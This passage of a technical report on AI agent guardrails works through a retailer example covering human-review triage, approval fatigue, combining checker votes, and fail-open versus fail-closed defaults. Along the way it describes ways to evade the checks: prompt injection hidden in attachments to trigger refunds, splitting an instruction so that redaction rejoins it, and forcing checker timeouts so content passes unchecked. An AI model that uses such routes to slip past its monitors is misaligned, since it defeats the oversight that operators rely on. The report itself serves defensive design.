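A small shortage of staff causes requests to expire every day. If 2,000 refunds need review each day and the team has 60 hours available, it can review 1,800, and the other 200 will reach their deadline unread. If 10% of those 200 are wrong, blocking them all stops 180 good refunds and costs $900, while reviewing them would have cost $400.

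When there are too many refunds to review, the ones to review first are those where a review saves the most money, not those that look riskiest. A review saves the cost of paying or blocking the refund, whichever is lower, minus the cost of the review. With accurate reviewers, the saving is largest for refunds with about a 5% chance of being wrong, at $2.76 each. Reviewing a refund with a 50% chance of being wrong saves only $0.50 because blocking it is already fairly cheap.

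### Approval habits

People who approve requests all day may stop reading them. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. Some users turn the prompts off. In 80 of the 290 reports of file damage in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the agent's actions were approved automatically. The study attributes the use of automatic approval to sessions with hundreds of prompts. It collected only cases where something went wrong, so it cannot show how often automatic approval leads to damage.

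People who are asked fewer questions do not necessarily answer them more carefully. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on every action, spent about eight seconds on each, and approved 40.3% of the seven unrequested actions. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories. They saw 10.9 prompts on average but approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

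One of those actions was a phone call to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone approved and many people might want. Excluding it, the rates are 32% and 61%, so the gap remains. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the second group saw only actions their own rules had sent them, and Yan later recruited extra people for that group alone. The sessions lasted about 11 minutes, too short to show what happens to a reviewer after months in the job.

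Writing rules in advance also settled little, because the second group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the action came up. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. All the groups still reported feeling highly in control, so reviewers' own reports are a poor measure of how much control they have.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, and whether they catch errors planted in the queue. The software must stop the planted errors even if a reviewer approves them. If approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy than the company's policy states.

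The retailer could plant 20 bad refunds a day among the 2,000 that go to review, which would give it 600 results after a month. If reviewers approved 24% of them, the retailer would know their error rate on bad refunds to within about 3.5 percentage points and could use the 24% in the formula for the band. If one refund in ten in the queue is bad, a reviewer who approves everything would be right about 90% of the time, so the retailer needs the planted refunds to tell that reviewer from a careful one.

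## Combining the results of several checkers

Suppose the kettle customer sends a message that contains a card number and has the courier's ten-page damage report attached. At the input check, the personal-data detector returns "redact" for the card number, the harm classifier returns "allow" for the message, and the injection detector times out on the report. The retailer needs one outcome, but common ways of combining these results give different ones.

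| Combining rule | Result for the kettle message |
|---|---|
| Majority vote on whether the message may continue | It continues, but the vote does not settle whether the card number goes with it |
| The first checker to answer decides | Redact or allow, depending on which checker is faster |
| Most restrictive vote, ignoring the failed check | Redact |
| Most restrictive vote, counting the failed check as a block | Block |

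### The most restrictive vote wins

MAS-Guard ranks its four decisions from most to least restrictive (block, confirmation, reflection, allow) and applies the most restrictive one that any checker has triggered. Kachuee and colleagues chose a fixed order so that the same votes always give the same result, without another model to settle disagreements. The result also doesn't depend on which checker answers first, and adding a checker can't make it less strict.

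*Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with fixed rules, explains why a majority vote is worse for payments. Rules can check limits and blocked accounts but cannot recognize when a payment note pressures the clerk not to call back. A model can recognize that pressure but may miss a limit. In a vote, a checker that cannot detect a problem can cancel the warning from one that can.

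The catalogue reports results from an invoice-payment agent built at a hackathon. Of 300 synthetic invoices that it should not have paid, the agent paid 178 with the model alone and 89 with the code checks alone. When either could stop a payment, it paid none. The combination also held 7 of 200 legitimate invoices, while the model alone held 2. The zero probably overstates how well the combination works, because it paid 29 of 600 on a blind set run before the team added later checks. The catalogue took these figures from the team's files without rerunning the tests.

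It advises against using the rule when wrongly stopping an item is as bad as wrongly passing it, or when stopping is itself harmful, as with an emergency call.

The rule also prevents exceptions. If the retailer recalls a kettle and wants to refund every buyer, a vote to allow cannot override a checker that objects. *Metis* (2026), a control layer for software agents, instead ranks the sources of its rules. A planning mode comes first, then protections for certain files and secrets, then ordinary rules, and the first source that applies decides. An explicit "allow" can therefore override a stricter default lower in the ranking. An outdated exception could override it too, so Metis puts the planning mode above the ordinary rules.

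### Where a single order strains

If redact and clarify were added to MAS-Guard's list, its outcomes could no longer be ranked by strictness, because neither of the two is simply stricter than the other. Redact lets a message continue immediately with some content removed, while clarify holds the whole message but may later release all of it.

Suppose a customer sends a retailer a message that includes a card number but not the order number, so one checker returns "redact" and another returns "clarify". If the retailer's system acts only on "clarify", it gets the order number but passes on the original message with the card number still in it. If it acts only on "redact", it never asks for the order number. The system needs to remove the card number first, then hold the redacted message while it asks for the order number.

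The remaining outcomes are easier to rank. Escalate outranks clarify because a customer's answer cannot replace a reviewer's approval, and block outranks both.

Two redactions can also conflict. If a customer's email address contains a phone number, one detector marks the whole address and another marks only the digits. Once the software replaces the address, the recorded position of the digits points at different text. Merging the overlapping spans before replacing them avoids this.

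Results cannot be merged if each checker returns a complete rewritten text, as with NVIDIA's "transform" outcome. If one checker removes a card number and another removes a postal address, choosing either version leaves in what the other checker removed. Such checkers have to run one after another, each on the previous one's output.

Redaction can create a violation. An attacker could split a forbidden instruction with a card number so that the injection detector does not recognise the instruction. If the software then deletes the number without leaving a placeholder, the two halves of the instruction join up. The other checkers therefore need to examine the redacted text too.

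### XACML's combining algorithms

XACML's decision point returns Indeterminate when it cannot evaluate a request. While combining rules, it also tracks what a failed rule *could* have returned. OASIS calls these extended Indeterminate values:

- **Indeterminate{D}** could have been Deny but not Permit. A rule that denies refunds on accounts under fraud investigation returns this if the fraud database is down.
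- **Indeterminate{P}** could have been Permit but not Deny. A rule that permits refunds within 30 days returns this if the order database is down.
- **Indeterminate{DP}** could have been either. It can come from a policy that contains both kinds of rule.

The *deny-overrides* algorithm uses this information to ignore failures that could not have changed the result. If any rule returns Deny, the result is Deny. Suppose no rule denies the refund and a recall rule permits it. The result is still Permit if the 30-day rule has failed, because that rule could only have added a second Permit. But if the fraud rule has failed, the result is Indeterminate{DP}, because a working fraud rule might have denied the refund.

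*Permit-overrides* works the opposite way. Any Permit decides the result, so if the recall rule permits the refund, it doesn't matter that the fraud rule fails to complete. If the only completed rule returns Deny and the 30-day rule fails to complete, the result is uncertain.

*Deny-unless-permit* returns Permit if at least one rule permits and Deny in every other case. One Permit therefore outweighs any number of denials, despite the strict-sounding name. The algorithm never returns Indeterminate, so if a rule fails and none permits, the result looks like an ordinary refusal.

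The closest XACML equivalent to a redact decision is a Permit with an *obligation*, an instruction that the enforcement point must carry out along with the decision. The retailer could write the card-number check this way, the harm check as a plain Permit, and the injection check as a rule that can only deny.

| Algorithm | Decision on the kettle message | Instruction to remove the card number |
|---|---|---|
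| Deny-overrides | Indeterminate | None |
| Permit-overrides | Permit | Depends on which rule runs first |
| Deny-unless-permit | Permit | Depends on which rule runs first |

XACML returns no obligations with an Indeterminate decision. A permit-biased enforcement point, which allows everything except Deny, would therefore forward the message with the card number in it. The other two algorithms can stop at the first Permit, so if the harm check runs first, the decision point may never reach the redaction rule. OASIS warns that the set of obligations can vary with the order of evaluation and recommends an ordered algorithm when this variation is unacceptable. The retailer would still have to put the redaction rule first or apply redactions in a separate step.

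The decision point also removes the extra letters before it returns its result, so the enforcement point receives a plain Indeterminate. The retailer should keep the full value, including the letters, in its own log.

### Required and advisory checkers

A checker that can only object resembles a deny rule in XACML, because whenever it fails, it might otherwise have objected. The retailer has to decide in advance which checkers it can do without.

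A *required checker* must complete before an item may pass, but an *advisory checker* need not. The label matters only when a checker fails to complete, so if an advisory checker completes and votes to block, the system still blocks the item.

*Hybrid AI Patterns* describes a "strict union", in which a failed call counts as the cautious outcome, and a "rule floor", in which the fixed rules' verdict stands if the model call fails and the result records that the model was absent. The catalogue recommends the floor when holding everything during an outage would do more harm than the violations that the rules alone would miss. MAS-Guard has an optional deadline for the whole evaluation. If it expires, the system cancels the unfinished checks, records the timeout and fails open.

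The retailer can make the same checker advisory at one point and required at another. The injection detector might be advisory for messages, where blocking every long attachment would annoy customers, and required for refunds, where a hidden instruction costs money. An attacker who controls the input may be able to cause a timeout, so an advisory checker should not be the only defence against them.

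### A combining algorithm

Applying redactions before ranking the votes gives a short procedure:

1. Resolve failures. A required checker that failed, was off or read only part of the input gets its fallback, such as block or escalate. An advisory one gets no vote, and the log records its absence. A partial check that found a violation keeps its vote.
2. Resolve abstentions. Each "cannot judge" becomes a vote under the rule for that checker.
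3. Apply redactions and recheck. The software merges overlapping spans, replaces them, and reruns the completed checks on the new text. If a detector still finds something to redact, its vote becomes a block.
4. Take the most restrictive vote, in the order block, escalate, clarify, redact, allow. If the item is held and later released, only the cleaned text continues.

*Jev-Guard* (2026), another guardrail for agents, includes a step much like the second. It changes an "allow" with a score below 0.55 to "ask", and its order is block, ask, allow. In automated runs, where nobody can answer, "ask" stops the action just as "block" does.

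The table runs the kettle message through the procedure twice, with block as the fallback for a required checker.

| Step | Injection detector required | Injection detector advisory |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Failures | The timeout becomes a vote to block | The timeout gives no vote, and the log records it |
| 2. Abstentions | None | None |
| 3. Redactions | The software replaces the card number, and the recheck finds nothing new | The same |
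| 4. Remaining votes | Redact, allow, block | Redact, allow |
| Outcome | Block | Redact |

In the first run, the software could stop after step 1, because nothing outranks a block. It would still need to redact the message before storing it.

In the second run, the model receives the cleaned message and a report that the injection detector has not checked. If the model then proposes the $40 refund, the detector runs again at the tool-call check. The detector is required there, so the payment cannot go out if the detector times out again.

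### Fifteen orders of three reviewers

The AuthorizationPairs benchmark, whose interface study showed how many apparent refusals were failed checks, also measures the downsides of adding reviewers. Jing and colleagues used 1,215 requests from public examples for OpenFGA and Cedar, two systems that evaluate access rules. These systems supplied the correct answers, with 448 requests forbidden and 767 lawful.

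Three reviewer models, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS Safeguard, each judged every request. The team then replayed the saved decisions under an all-must-allow rule, in which a request reaches a later reviewer only if the earlier ones allowed it. The reviewers can be used alone, in six ordered pairs or in six ordered triples, which gives fifteen arrangements. Order never changes which requests get through, so there are only seven results, one for each combination of reviewers.

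| Reviewers that must all allow | Forbidden requests approved (of 448) | Lawful requests approved (of 767) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 261 | 656 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 757 |
| Safeguard | 12 | 588 |
| 9B and 27B | 1 | 648 |
| 9B and Safeguard | 11 | 503 |
| 27B and Safeguard | 0 | 586 |
| All three | 0 | 502 |

How much a second reviewer helps depends on which one is already in use. Adding the 27B model to the 9B model removed 260 wrong approvals and lost only eight lawful ones. Adding the 9B model to the 27B model would gain nothing and would lose 109 lawful approvals.

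The 27B model's only wrong approval let a user view a folder because he owned a document inside it. Adding Safeguard removed that error but vetoed 171 lawful requests, of which Safeguard denied 166 and gave no usable decision on five. These vetoes were hard to predict from Safeguard's earlier results on the part of the benchmark written in ordinary language, where it judged all 160 inputs correctly.

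On this mix of requests, the second reviewer is worthwhile only if a wrong approval costs more than 171 times as much as a lost lawful one. The retailer's ratio for refunds is 20. Wrong refunds are also much rarer than forbidden requests were in the test. If a share π of requests is forbidden, the break-even ratio becomes

((1 − π) ÷ π) × 171 × 448 ÷ 767

If 1% of refunds are wrong, Safeguard would stop about 9,900 good refunds for each wrong one it prevents. On 20,000 refunds a day, it would prevent about $45 of wrong payments and stop about 4,400 good refunds, at a cost of $22,000. The $45 is uncertain because it is based on one error in 448, but even ten times that amount would not change the decision. The bigger assumption is that the error rates would be the same on the retailer's refunds.

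The order of the checkers affects the number of reviews but not the decisions. Running Safeguard first took 1,815 reviews in total, compared with 1,973 when the 27B model ran first, because Safeguard sent fewer requests on to the next checker.

### How false positives accumulate

Under an all-must-allow rule, a good item has to get past every checker. If two checkers make errors independently, with false positive rates *f*₁ and *f*₂ and false negative rates *m*₁ and *m*₂, the combined rates are:

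- false positives: 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂)
- false negatives: *m*₁ × *m*₂

Suppose 1,000 of the retailer's million daily replies are harmful. Its harm classifier misses 10% of those and wrongly stops 3% of good replies. The retailer is considering a second classifier with the same error rates.

| Arrangement | Harmful replies delivered | Good replies stopped | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 100 | 30,000 | $11,000 |
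| Two, stop if either flags | 10 | 59,000 | $12,300 |
| Two, stop only if both flag | 190 | 900 | $9,700 |

Letting the second classifier also stop replies catches 90 more harmful ones, but the extra false positives cost more than those catches save. Stopping a reply only when both classifiers flag it is cheapest here. Above about 1,300 harmful replies a day, stopping on either flag becomes cheaper. Ten such classifiers, any of which could stop a reply, would wrongly stop 26% of good replies.

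*ReAP* (2026) compares the same two arrangements for detectors that warn when a robot is about to fail. In 150 runs of one robot-control model, acting on either alarm caught 21 more failures than waiting for both, with 15 more false alarms. For a second model, it caught 13 more failures with only two more false alarms.

Requiring two flags makes sense only for checkers that look for the same thing. The retailer could treat its two harm classifiers as one checker, but it should not require both the injection detector and a harm classifier to flag. Requiring both harm classifiers to flag also means that an attacker needs to evade only one of them.

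Real checkers' errors are rarely independent. In the worst case, their false positives fall on different items and the rates add up, as *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) notes about its own pair of robot-failure detectors. If this happened with the retailer's two classifiers, and both also missed exactly the same harmful replies, stopping on either flag would cost about $17,000 a day and catch no more harmful replies than one classifier alone.

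In AuthorizationPairs, a request passed the combined check only if both Qwen3.5-9B and Safeguard approved it. If their errors had been independent, the pair would have approved about 503 lawful requests and 7 forbidden ones. It approved 503 lawful requests, as expected, but 11 forbidden ones, because Qwen3.5-9B also approved 11 of the 12 forbidden requests that Safeguard approved.

The invoice agent had the opposite result. On its blind set, the model alone paid 337 of the 600 bad invoices and the code checks alone paid 174. If their errors had been independent, the two together would have paid about 98, but they paid 29. A model and code checks have different weaknesses, so they are more useful together than two models that make the same mistakes.

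The first check in a chain determines which cases reach the second, so the second check's error rates can differ from those of the whole chain. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) tested AttriGuard, a defence that automatically passes some tool calls and sends nearly all the others to a stricter review. The review was more likely to block unauthorised calls, stopping 85% of those it examined and 66% of the authorised ones. But a larger share of the unauthorised calls passed automatically, so the whole chain blocked only 36% of them, compared with 47% of the authorised calls. The difference between those overall rates could be chance, as its 95% interval includes zero. The retailer would miss such a problem if it measured only the second check.

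## Allow or block when a checker is down

Suppose the retailer's harm classifier stops responding for 30 minutes. At a million messages a day, about 20,833 arrive in that time. The retailer has to decide in advance whether to block those messages (fail closed) or allow them (fail open).

### The case for failing closed

1. The retailer runs the classifier because some messages do harm if nothing stops them.
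2. Those messages keep arriving during the outage, and without the classifier nobody can tell which they are.
3. The retailer cannot take back a harmful message after delivering it, whereas a customer whose message it wrongly stopped can send it again.
4. Attackers can cause some failures and wait for others, so the unchecked messages may be worse than usual.
5. Staff soon hear about a service that has stopped, but may never learn that it ran unchecked.
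6. Therefore the retailer should stop all messages until the classifier recovers.

Penserai's *LLM Guardrails*, a documentation page for the Acteon gateway, argues for blocking because owners who turn on a safety check assume that no action can go ahead unless the check has run. Acteon used to let actions through when its checker failed, but Penserai has since changed the default to blocking. Park and colleagues favor blocking because a password their checker misses in a prompt is leaked permanently, while a wrong block only inconveniences a developer.

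That comparison is between one leak and one wrong block. But during an outage, a retailer that fails closed may wrongly block a thousand messages for every harmful one it stops. Some of those customers will shop elsewhere instead of resending their messages.

### The case for failing open

1. Almost all messages are harmless, and a broken classifier does not make the retailer's customers any more dangerous.
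2. Stopping every message is what a classifier with a 100% false positive rate would do, and nobody would install one.
3. Other layers still work. The model declines many harmful requests by itself, and the other two checkers are still running.
4. Stopping the service can do harm too. A customer whose new kettle is smoking needs an answer now.
5. If a checker often takes the whole service down with it, staff will be tempted to remove it, and then it protects nobody.
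6. Therefore the retailer should let messages through until the classifier recovers.

Cisco's *Fail modes*, which documents the DefenseClaw guardrail for coding agents, also argues that disabling a developer's tool whenever a helper process restarts is worse than going without inspection for a short time. Penserai accepts failing open when a missed action would do more harm than a security bypass. Its example is an advisory check on an internal process that must not stall because another company's model is down. Penserai asks owners to write the reason in the configuration file, so that their successors know the choice was deliberate.

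Each company needs to check whether its other layers still work when one checker is down. If the retailer runs all three checkers on one server, a single fault can disable them all.

The two arguments differ mainly in their assumptions about how many of the unchecked messages are harmful, how many of those the other layers would stop, and how much damage delivering a harmful message does compared with blocking a harmless one. With estimates of all three, the retailer can calculate which fallback would do less damage.

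### The break-even share

Let *q* be the share of items that are harmful during the outage, and *r* the probability that no other layer stops a harmful one. As before, *H* is the cost of letting a harmful item through and *B* the cost of blocking a good one. The expected costs per item are:

- allow: *q* × *r* × *H*
- block: (1 − *q*) × *B*

Blocking is cheaper when *qrH* > (1 − *q*)*B*. Collecting the terms with *q* gives *q*(*B* + *rH*) > *B*, so the retailer should block when

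*q* > *B* ÷ (*B* + *rH*)

For messages, *H* is $50 and *B* is $0.20. If the other layers stop half of the harmful messages, *r* is 0.5 and the break-even share is 0.2 ÷ 25.2, or 0.79%. The table applies this to the 30-minute outage.

| Share of messages that are harmful | Harmful messages | Cost of allowing all | Cost of blocking all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 21 | $521 | $4,162 |
| 0.79% | 165 | $4,134 | $4,134 |
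| 1% | 208 | $5,208 | $4,125 |
| 5% | 1,042 | $26,042 | $3,958 |

If one message in a thousand is harmful, failing open saves the retailer about $3,600. At one in a hundred, failing closed saves about $1,100. The cost of blocking hardly changes because most messages are good in every row, and it can never exceed $4,167. The cost of allowing rises in proportion to the harmful share, so underestimating *q* can cost much more than overestimating it.

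The length of the outage is not in the formula because an outage twice as long would double both costs. In practice, *B* probably rises as an outage goes on. A customer who gets through ten minutes later has lost little, but one who tries all evening may give up on the shop.

The other layers affect the result as much as the cost of harm does. The break-even share falls to 0.4% with no other protection (*r* = 1) and rises to 3.8% if the other layers stop nine harmful messages in ten. The retailer can estimate *r* by switching off the classifier in a test copy of the assistant, sending it messages known to be harmful, and counting how many still get a harmful reply.

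Refunds have a higher break-even share because blocking a good one costs $5. With *H* at $100 and *r* again at 0.5, the share is 5 ÷ 55, or 9.1%. About 417 refunds are requested in half an hour. If 1% of them are wrong, paying them all costs $208 and blocking them all costs $2,062.

On ordinary traffic, then, failing open is cheaper even for refunds. Requiring the injection detector for refunds still makes sense because of attackers. A few damage reports with hidden instructions to refund whole accounts could cause about 41 wrong refunds in the half hour, which is enough to make blocking cheaper. A refund can also wait for the detector to recover, which costs less than refusing it.

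### Why failed checks attract harmful items

The break-even calculation depends on the share of content that is harmful *during the outage*, which can be much higher than on a normal day. Penserai warns that if the system fails open, an attacker who can force a checker into errors can bypass it. An attacker can also wait for an outage they didn't cause.

The retailer cannot measure *q* while the classifier is down, but it needs only the average value of *q* to calculate the expected cost of each choice. Suppose 0.1% of messages are harmful in nine outages out of ten, and the tenth coincides with an attack in which 10% are harmful. The average is 1.09%, which is above the break-even share. Allowing would cost an average of $5,677 per 30-minute outage, and blocking would cost $4,121. Allowing becomes cheaper only if fewer than about 7% of outages involve such an attack.

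Those attack figures are invented, and a real retailer would also start with a guess. After each outage, it can improve the guess by running the restored classifier over the messages stored during the outage and counting the harmful ones.

Isolated failures need a separate calculation from general outages. In an outage, every check fails, so a failure is no evidence against any particular message. If the classifier fails on one message and works on the next, something in the first message may have caused the failure.

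Suppose the classifier fails on 0.1% of good messages and 5% of harmful ones, and that 0.1% of all messages are harmful. Out of a million messages, it fails on 999 good ones and 50 harmful ones. Harmful messages make up 4.8% of these failures, nearly 50 times their share of all messages. Letting all 1,049 through costs $1,250, while blocking them costs $200. The retailer could therefore block messages when failures are isolated, even if it lets them through during a general outage.

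The system would need a way to tell an isolated failure from an outage without relying on customers' messages. It could send the classifier a harmless test message every few seconds. If the classifier handles the test messages but fails on a customer's, the failure is isolated. If it fails on both, the classifier is down, though an attacker may still have caused the outage. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates that attackers can also make guardrails deny service, so failing closed does not remove the incentive to attack the checker.

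A fail-open outage is also easy to miss. With a 3% false positive rate, the harm classifier normally blocks about 625 good messages in half an hour. During the outage it blocks none, so a graph of blocked messages would look as if there were simply fewer messages to block. Penserai advises owners to set alerts on checker errors first and to treat the share of denials as a secondary signal. Its sample alert goes off when errors average more than 0.1 per second over five minutes. The retailer receives about 11.6 messages per second, so the alert would go off if just under 1% of checks failed.

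### What a required checker does to uptime

A fail-closed checker adds its own downtime to the model's. Suppose the model works 99.9% of the time and the checker 99.5%. Customers get an answer only when both work, which is 99.4% of the time (0.999 × 0.995) if the two fail independently. Over 30 days, the service is down for about 4.3 hours, compared with 0.7 hours for the model alone.

The independence assumption makes little difference. If the model and the checker were never down at the same time, the total would still be about 4.3 hours, and if all of the model's downtime fell within the checker's, it would be 3.6 hours.

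In the independent case, the checker adds 3.6 hours of downtime a month, during which about 150,000 messages arrive. Blocking them would cost about $30,000. Letting them through would cost about $3,700 if 0.1% are harmful and the other layers stop half of those. A more reliable checker would reduce both costs. At 99.9% uptime, it would add only 0.7 hours of downtime, and blocking would cost about $24,000 less.

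Each checker that a service requires adds to its downtime. If three required checkers are each available 99.5% of the time and fail independently, the service is down for about 11 hours a month. The total is lower if they tend to fail together. Running them on separate servers prevents one fault from disabling all three, but this helps customers only if the service can continue when one checker is missing.

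Timeouts can reduce availability more than outages do. At least 5% of checks would fail under the two-second limit considered earlier, so a fail-closed service would block at least as many messages as if it were down for 36 hours a month.

### Failing open as a recognised weakness

Security standards mostly favour failing closed. MITRE, a US non-profit, lists "failing open" as *CWE-636* in its Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of software and hardware flaws. A product has this weakness if its design makes it respond to an error by falling back to a less secure state than other available options. MITRE says the usual motive is to "fail functional", which keeps administration and support costs down, and that failing open gives administrators at least a false sense of security.

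One of MITRE's examples is a network switch, which normally sends each message only to the machine it is meant for. If its address table overflows, the switch may send every message to every machine, including an eavesdropper's. MITRE recommends limiting the table entries for each connection so that the rest of the switch keeps working. It accepts that owners may need to choose how to respond to failure, but wants the default to be safe.

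OWASP, a non-profit organisation, included "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions" in the 2025 edition of its list of ten major web application risks. According to eSecurity Planet's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released*, the category covers unhandled errors, error messages that reveal sensitive information, and systems that fail open when they should deny access. The recommended design is to fail closed.

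MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* lists 24 weaknesses, including CWE-636. Several others match guardrail failures described earlier. A program that blocks on "violation" and allows every other label, including ones it doesn't recognise, has a "missing default case". A program that ignores the error object from Azure's content filter has an "unchecked error condition".

Read literally, CWE-636 would apply to every fail-open guardrail, even an advisory check on harmless internal messages, because blocking is always available and more secure. The entry covers what an attacker can gain but includes no comparison with the harm of stopping good traffic. That comparison matters in content checking because nearly all the requests that a fail-closed system stops during an outage would have passed the check.

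The standards are still a good reason to fail closed by default and to require an argument for any exception, but they do not show how often fail-open designs cause trouble. GCVE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists 129 records that cite CWE-636, including some duplicates. MITRE noted in 2008 that such design flaws were rarely reported publicly because the flaws are hard to fix.

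### Defaults in shipped products

Software companies disagree about the right default. LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* describes how LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to language models, connects to a content checker called Vigil Guard. OpenAI's *Quickstart* and Mend's *Error handling* cover libraries that add checks to model calls. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* covers hooks, which are scripts or other checks that the coding agent Claude Code runs at set points, such as just before a tool call.

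| Product | Default when a check fails | Reason given | How the owner can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard (Park and colleagues) | Block | A leak is irreversible, while a wrong block is an inconvenience | No option described |
| Acteon (Penserai) | Block | Owners expect a check they turned on to run, and attackers can force errors | Set *fail_open* to true |
| Vigil Guard through LiteLLM | Block | Keeps unscanned content away from the model | Set *unreachable_fallback* to "fail_open" |
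| DefenseClaw (Cisco) | Allow, with a warning | A restart should not disable a developer's tool | Separate settings for an unreachable gateway and a malformed answer |
| OpenAI Guardrails | Allow | None | Turn on a strict mode that raises an error |
| Mend's library | Allow, and mark the check as failed | An execution error is not a safety violation | Turn on a strict mode that raises an error |
| Claude Code hooks (Anthropic) | Usually continue to the normal permission rules | None | Set *onFailure* to "block" on script and HTTP hooks |

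The difference comes partly from what each check protects. One password that PolicyGuard misses can harm a company far more than many interrupted prompts. The type of product does not explain the difference, since PolicyGuard, DefenseClaw and Claude Code's hooks all deal with coding agents.

LiteLLM sensibly limits its fail-open option to cases where Vigil Guard is unreachable or returns an invalid response. The option never overrides a decision to block, and LiteLLM logs the failure before letting the request continue.

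PolicyGuard is designed to block a prompt when the checker's answer is not valid JSON, but the published test did not apply this rule strictly. Of the checker's 927 answers, 93 were not valid JSON, and the team used a fallback parser to recover verdicts from them. If the software had blocked all 93, and permitted prompts made up the same share of them as of the whole test, the false positive rate would have been about 13% instead of 3%. Two of the other models tested, Ministral 8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, always returned valid JSON. A buyer therefore needs to know how often the chosen model gives invalid answers before deciding to fail closed on them.

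**DefenseClaw.** Before a coding agent acts, a script from Cisco's DefenseClaw asks a separate process, the gateway, for a decision. If the gateway is unreachable or returns a server error, the setting *DEFENSECLAW_STRICT_AVAILABILITY* determines whether the agent may proceed. If the gateway's answer is malformed or contains no action, *hook_fail_mode* determines this instead. Cisco separates these cases because an unreachable gateway may only be restarting, while an unusable answer probably means that somebody has misconfigured the system and needs to know.

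Both settings let the item through by default. Cisco recommends the following combinations:

| Deployment | Gateway unreachable | Malformed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's laptop, build server or best-effort production | Allow | Allow |
| Strict production for one customer | Allow | Block |
| Regulated service for several customers | Block | Block |

Another reason to be stricter about malformed answers is that they may be caused by one particular request, whereas an unreachable gateway affects every request. Isolated failures are more likely to involve harmful items.

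DefenseClaw's settings are easy to misread. If an administrator sets *hook_fail_mode* to "closed", the guardrail still fails open when the gateway goes down. Older settings, such as *codex.fail_mode*, default to "closed" but have no effect on what the scripts do.

OpenAI calls the default in its guardrail library "Fail-Safe Mode". If a check cannot run, for example because the configuration names a model that does not exist, the library returns *tripwire_triggered=False* and continues, just as it does when a check runs and finds nothing. This default is nearly the opposite of what Saltzer and Schroeder meant by fail-safe defaults. OpenAI calls its strict mode "Fail-Secure".

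Mend uses the same two names and the same default, but its result also contains *execution_failed=True*, so a program can detect that the check did not run and apply its own fallback. The retailer could use this to let messages continue while stopping refunds.

When a Claude Code hook script ends, it returns a numeric exit code. In most cases, 0 means success, 2 blocks the action, and any other code is an error that does not block. Most programs return 1 when they fail, so a policy script that crashes usually lets the tool call continue. The same happens if the script times out, or never starts because an administrator mistyped its location. Anthropic warns about the exit codes and advises administrators to watch for an error notice the first time a policy hook runs.

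A tool call that continues after a failed hook still has to pass Claude Code's normal permission rules, which help determine *r* in the cost formula. If the rules require a person to approve the call, *r* may be low, though the approval studies described earlier suggest it will not be close to zero. If the user has turned off approval prompts, *r* may be close to 1, and the hook should block when it fails.

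Claude Code also fails closed in some cases. In its auto mode, a classifier decides whether to allow tool calls, and Claude Code can deny a call if the classifier returns no verdict. It also blocks a change of model if the hook checking that change times out.

Because there are so many exceptions and misleading names, the retailer should test how its guardrail handles a failed checker before relying on it. The retailer can shut down each checker in a test environment and propose a refund that the checker would normally stop. It should then repeat the test with the checker running but returning nonsense, because a product that blocks the refund in one case may allow it in the other.

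## Defaults between allowing and blocking everything

When the harm classifier goes down for half an hour, the retailer has at least eight fallbacks between letting all 20,833 messages through and blocking them all. A system can try several in turn.

| Fallback | What it protects | What it costs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry within a time budget | Items caught by a brief fault | A short wait and extra load on the checker | The checker is really down |
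| Second, independent checker | Safety and service together | Running another checker | Both checkers fail for the same reason |
| Simpler rule set | Against violations that are easy to describe | More missed violations | Attackers choose other words |
| Last known good configuration | Service after a bad update | Rules may be out of date | The fault is in the code, or the update closed a security hole |
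| Read-only service | Money and records | Refunds and changes have to wait | Looking something up is itself the harm |
| Holding queue | Items that can wait | Delay, then a backlog | The customer needs an answer now |
| Fixed safe reply | Against harmful model output | The question goes unanswered | The reply doesn't fit the situation |
| Release with later review | Service | Harm happens before anyone looks | The harm can't be undone |

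### Retries and second checkers

Retries work well against brief, random faults. If a classifier checks a million messages a day and fails at random on 1% of calls, one retry reduces the failures from 10,000 messages a day to 100. The time budget limits the total wait across all attempts. Three seconds might be right for a chat message, while a refund can wait an hour.

Retries make an outage worse by adding calls to the classifier. One retry per message doubles the calls from about 12 a second to 23. If the chat software and the guardrail each make up to three attempts, a single message can cause nine calls. The usual remedy is *exponential backoff*, where each wait is twice as long as the last, plus a random amount so that the callers don't all retry at the same moment.

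A second checker helps during longer outages. With one required checker that works 99.5% of the time and a model that works 99.9%, the service was down for about 4.3 hours a month. If the retailer has two such checkers, either one is enough, and they fail independently, the share of time the service is down becomes

1 − 0.999 × (1 − 0.005²) = 0.001025

That is about 0.74 hours in 30 days, and the model causes nearly all of it. Both checkers would be down together for only about 65 seconds.

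But two checkers rarely fail independently. They may share a server, a network, a login service or a faulty update, or the same attachment may crash both. If 10% of each checker's downtime comes from a shared cause, they are down together for about 22 minutes a month, about 20 times as long as the formula predicts. The service is then down for 1.1 hours in total.

An outage in Google's UK region shows how duplicate components can fail together. According to Google Cloud (2026), a data centre there had two electricity feeds, backup generators, and two controllers to start the generators. In October 2026, one feed failed while the other was disconnected for repairs. Both controllers ran the same logic and read the same sensors, which still showed voltage on the disconnected line, so neither started the generators. Staff tried to switch the supply remotely, but the command went through the same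 control system, which blocked it because of the same reading.

The work that moved to neighbouring zones then overloaded them. The retailer could have the same problem if its second classifier normally handled 5% of messages, because an outage of the first would multiply the second's load by 20.

### Circuit breakers

If the classifier is down and the time budget is three seconds, every customer waits the full three seconds and the classifier still returns no result. About 35 requests are waiting at any moment, and retries keep sending it more requests while it restarts.

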